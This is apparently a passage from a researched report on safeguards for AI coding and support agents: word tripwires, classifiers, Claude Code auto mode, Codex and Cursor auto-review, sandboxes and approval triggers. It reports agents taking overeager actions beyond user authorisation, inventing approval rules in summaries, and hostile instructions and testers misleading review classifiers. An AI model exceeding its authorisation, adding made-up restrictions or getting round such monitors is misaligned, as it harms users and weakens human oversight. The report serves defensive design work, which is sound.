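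The browser study suggests that a warning should state the important facts in its main text. Chrome put the specific error there, and the share of users who continued past the warning varied by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox showed the error only in a later dialog, where it made little difference. Users rarely looked for more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of identity warnings.

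Extra clicks have often failed to stop people from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Of the people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's identity warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that additional steps rarely change their minds.

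Better wording has limits too, because an explanation of a command's effect helps only if the reviewer reads it. Most testers in Anthropic's test approved the command, even though Anthropic describes it as clearly dangerous.

### Planted test alarms

Another remedy is to show reviewers fake threats from time to time and tell them immediately whether they caught each one. Many countries require this in airport baggage screening. Software projects a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take more training.

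Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary pictures contained a T. Adding 50 test pictures with feedback made the students better at finding the Ts in the ordinary pictures, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Spreading the test pictures among the ordinary ones worked about as well as showing them in one block where half the pictures contained a T.

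Further experiments suggested that the test pictures work by making targets seem more common, and that they help only when they resemble the real targets. Planting `rm -rf` commands as tests might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an agent that sends passwords to an outside address.

Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

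A company could copy the method of Anthropic's experiment for agents by changing the text of a prompt without running the command. Adding ten planted commands a day to the earlier company's 209 alarms would raise the share of alarms that look dangerous from about 4% to 9%. Reviewers would spend ten more minutes a day on review.

Even if planted commands didn't improve reviewers' attention, the company could use them to measure the catch rate. If reviewers blocked 14 of 100 planted commands, their true catch rate for commands of that kind would probably be between 8% and 22%. The company could then use its own figure in the chain calculation instead of one from testers who had nothing to lose.

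## Combining word rules with other safeguards

Improving a tripwire's word list helps little if reviewers approve most of the dangerous actions the tripwire flags. Designers therefore combine word rules with other safeguards, such as a second detector, a check on an action's amount or recipient, or a limit on what the agent can access.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose the company from the earlier examples adds a classifier to its tripwire. Each has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. The company can combine them in two ways:

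- **Both must fire.** A harmless action raises an alarm only if both detectors get it wrong, so the false positive rate falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.
- **Either suffices.** A dangerous action gets through only if both detectors miss it, so recall rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. The false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%.

The table applies this to the company's 10,000 daily actions, 10 of them dangerous. In the last two rows, each detector flags half of the harmless actions that the other flags and misses half of the dangerous actions that the other misses.

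| | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire alone | 1.0 | 200 | 4% |
| Both must fire, independent errors | 1.9 | 4 | 67% |
| Either suffices, independent errors | 0.1 | 396 | 2% |
| Both must fire, half the errors shared | 1.5 | 100 | 8% |
| Either suffices, half the errors shared | 0.5 | 300 | 3% |

With shared errors, requiring both the word rule and the classifier to fire removes only half of the false alarms, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. Accepting an alert from either one removes half of the misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. If the two shared all their errors, the classifier would add nothing.

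Detectors tend to make the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. A word rule and a classifier that reads only the command may both wrongly flag a commit message that mentions `rm`, and both miss a destructive script with a harmless name. Adding a detector that uses other evidence, such as whether a folder has a backup, can therefore improve on the word rule more than adding an equally accurate one that reads the same text.

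Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured an either-suffices system with 23 rules. Each rule is a written description, such as "permanently deletes data", and a model estimates whether it applies to an action. With one-sentence descriptions, a model called Jev 1.14 wrongly matched a rule about 2.5% of the time. Independent errors at that rate would interrupt 44% of harmless actions, but the system interrupted 30.6%, so some errors probably overlapped. (The 2.5% also covers wrong matches on dangerous actions, which may explain part of the gap.)

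Adding examples and counterexamples to each description reduced both kinds of error, which switching between "both" and "either" cannot do. Recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and interruptions fell to 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses such rules, and AI models wrote and labelled the test actions. But the improvement also held on 16 scenarios written later, where interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions.

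### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode is now the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It combines fixed rules, two model checks and a person, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

1. **Fixed rules.** Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without further checks. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
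2. **Fast check.** For everything else, a model gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **Reasoned check.** If the fast check flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before it answers.
4. **Another attempt.** If the reasoned check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
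5. **A person.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If it is running without a user present, it ends the process.

The agent therefore usually just has to try again after a false alarm from the classifier, while every false alarm from a tripwire takes up a person's time.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. "Overeager" actions are ones where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

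| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full chain | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is blocked only if both checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The reasoned check removed about 95% of the fast check's false alarms but also let through about 11% of the overeager actions the fast check had caught. At the earlier company's base rate of 0.1%, precision would rise from about 1% to 17%.

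The 17% figure is nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. An ask rule for force-pushes can't make this mistake because it doesn't consider consent, but it also interrupts users who explicitly requested a force-push. The rule and the classifier are useful together because they fail for different reasons.

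The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, including both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

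### Why auto mode sets broad allow rules aside

Fixed rules run before the classifier, so an allow rule for every command starting with `python` would let the agent run any script without review, and the chain's recall on those commands would be zero however good the classifier was. Auto mode therefore ignores rules that permit any shell command, any script in languages such as Python, or any package manager's "run" command. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply.

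Anthropic says its list of overly broad rules is incomplete. The ignored rules stay in the user's settings file and take effect again in other modes.

### Later tests of auto mode

Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the study of paid testers. In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

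Auto mode can do much worse on ambiguous requests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside stress test using requests with an unclear target or scope. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the miss rate reached 81% and that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Some of those actions were probably edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts.

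### Similar systems from OpenAI and Cursor

In Codex, the main trigger for review is an attempt to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders as examples. A separate agent then approves or denies the request. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

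- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts instead of three. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of requests in real traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The 99.1% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because OpenAI compared the agent's decisions with users' approvals, and users also approve dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers misled the reviewing agent.

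Cursor, the code editor, uses a similar order. Allowlisted calls run immediately, calls that can run in a sandbox do so, and a classifier handles the rest, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*. The classifier can open files, so it can read a script before judging a command such as `python script.py`. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, but they don't give a miss rate.

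Anthropic commissioned a comparison on 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off. The models apparently resisted most attacks on their own. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

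### Language models that sort alarms

A language model can also check a tripwire's alarms and close the ones it classifies as harmless before a person reads them. Two studies from late 2026 tested this on security alerts.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's computer systems and hid attacks among ordinary activity. Two Google models sorted the resulting alerts.

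| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day before sorting | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| False alarms a day after sorting | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The last row is lower because one attack can set off several alerts.

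Suppose a model closed 90% of the earlier company's false alarms and a third of its real ones. Reviewers would get about 26 alarms a day instead of 209, and six would be real instead of nine. To stop as many dangerous actions as before, they would have to catch 1.5 times as large a share of the real alarms they see. That is impossible for a reviewer who already catches 80%, and one who catches 13.6% would need to reach about 20%, more than the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions. The shorter queue would save time but might still reduce safety.

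Canale had more success when a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 kept none of the other 25 from analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, however, it kept four attacks from them.

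The system's better detectors contributed to this result along with the policy, because they often raised several alerts about one attack. In the first three runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every attack still had another alert open. An agent that deletes a folder with one command may set off only one alert, and closing it would leave no others open.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had language models use a search tool to investigate 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Five common approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The models often treated an empty search result as evidence of safety, even though they might only have searched for the wrong thing.

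Having a model review its own decisions made them worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones into errors. The model used the same conversation for the review as for the original decision, so it often reinterpreted old evidence instead of finding more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it in a separate conversation, and a third makes the final judgement. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

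The test alerts were easier to separate than most. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of attack alerts, fewer than the new system missed, although nobody could have chosen that policy without the labels. The test therefore provides limited evidence of how the system would perform when one rule fires on both attacks and routine work.

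### Triggers that don't depend on wording

A structured trigger checks the fields that a tool will use, rather than the words around them. A support agent's refund tool might take an amount and an account number, for example. The gate could require approval if the amount exceeds $200 or the account is new, however the agent describes the refund. Four kinds of trigger are common:

- **The tool's name** works for a tool that does one thing, such as deleting a customer record. It doesn't help with a shell, because every command uses the same tool.
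- **An amount** is easy to compare with a limit. The gate also needs a running total, or ten refunds of $150 would pass a $200 limit.
- **A recipient** can reveal that data or money is going somewhere new. The list of known recipients must come from a source that an attacker can't edit, as Kekatos and colleagues' planted account details showed.
- **Reversibility** separates mistakes that the company can undo from those it can't. Someone has to decide which actions belong in which group.

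*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for web agents that uses reversibility to decide when to ask the user for approval. The system's developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so an LLM judge decides whether to ask.

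AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three levels of oversight that also take impact into account. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run and notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default.

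Labelling tools by hand takes work when an agent has hundreds of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a language model labelled 100 new tools. It agreed with human labellers on the main action for 90 of them, but on the full set of labels for only 69. Keyword matching on verbs did worse, because it missed consequences that were clear only from a tool's description and fields together. A person should therefore check the labels of the most powerful tools.

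Structured triggers can still cause many false alarms. For example, a rule that flags irreversible actions would flag every email a support agent sends, which may be hundreds a day. Requiring two conditions, such as an irreversible action and a new recipient, reduces the interruptions but misses more actions that need review, just as requiring two detectors to agree does.

### Sandboxes and trial runs

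A sandbox limits what a command can do, whatever its wording. If the operating system lets an agent write only to the folder "site", the agent can't delete a folder elsewhere with `rm`, `git clean` or a Python script.

But a sandbox allows any change inside the permitted area, good or bad. If the only copy of a client's photographs is in "site", the agent can still delete it. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need upkeep, because each new capability requires configuration and many tasks need network access. Every exception to the sandbox's limits increases what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do.

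Wu and colleagues use a sandbox to find out what a command does before making its effects permanent. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command without network access, and records the files it changed and the connections it attempted. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

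This helps with commands like `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. It may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. To test such cases, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file. They paired each task with a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe versions blocked |
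|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules plus an LLM judge) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Without the record of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

The tasks were designed to put text-based checks at a disadvantage. The gap was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks, where 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these aren't error rates for Anthropic's own set-up.

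A trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email or a change to a remote database. A program may also behave differently the next time, or detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions. Wu and colleagues didn't test such programs. The median review took 3.2 seconds, which is much longer than a word rule takes but about as long as the same model took without the record of effects.

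### Agents that decide when to ask

An agent can also stop and ask on its own initiative, which suits questions that no outside rule can anticipate, such as which of two similar customers the user means. Magentic-UI's agent has instructions to seek clarification when a task is unclear, and help when it is stuck, but to try the other agents in the system first. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this wording through informal use and found it hard to improve systematically, because there is no agreed right moment to interrupt someone.

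Small changes in such instructions can matter a great deal. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied agents on synthetic office and coding tasks whose original instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." The agents sometimes guessed that an ordinary action needed approval. They could then write this guess into the summary that replaces their earlier history in a long task, where it looked like a real rule.

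Chu replaced the sentence with one explaining that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. Each version ran in 1,920 episodes.

| Episodes in which the agent asked about | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| an action that needed no approval | 278 | 112 |
| an action that needed approval | 1,030 | 1,015 |

Needless requests fell by 60%, while necessary ones hardly changed. A second experiment used new tasks and 3,840 episodes per version. Agents asked about actions that needed approval in 2,205 episodes with the old sentence and 2,199 with the new one. Invented restrictions in the summaries fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

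The experiments used two small open models, and every necessary approval was written in the rules or the request. If a company's rules are incomplete, the new sentence could discourage the agent from asking questions it should ask. The sentence also didn't make the agents obey more often. In the second experiment, unauthorised actions rose from 244 to 260, a difference that could be due to chance.

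Summaries can also contain false approvals. In some of Chu's tasks, a person approved an action and then withdrew the approval, but the summary left out the withdrawal and the next stage of the agent took the action. The gate should therefore keep its own record of approvals instead of relying on the agent's notes.

### Matching safeguards to cases

The table pairs each safeguard with the kind of case it handles best.

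| Case | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub token in a request to an unknown address | word rule with a recipient check | misses secrets without a fixed form |
| A customer types "talk to a human" | word rule | misses unusual phrasing |
| Routine builds and tests | sandbox | allows damage inside the permitted folders |
| A project script with unclear effects | trial run in a sandbox | can't undo outside effects |
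| A large refund or a new payee | structured trigger | interrupts legitimate payments |
| A command that may exceed the user's request | classifier or LLM judge | can misread consent |
| An instruction with two possible meanings | the agent asks | the agent may guess instead |
| A change to a production database | ask rule and a careful reviewer | depends on the reviewer's attention |

The order of these safeguards matters as much as which ones are chosen. Deny and ask rules should run before any model, so that no model can override them. The sandbox should then handle as much routine work as possible, leaving the classifier with the actions that need judgement. In Codex's figures, this left only 7.2% of actions for the reviewing agent.

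An ask-list combined with other safeguards can be short because it doesn't have to catch every deletion. It can cover a few actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to recognise, such as force-pushes or commands that name a production database. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
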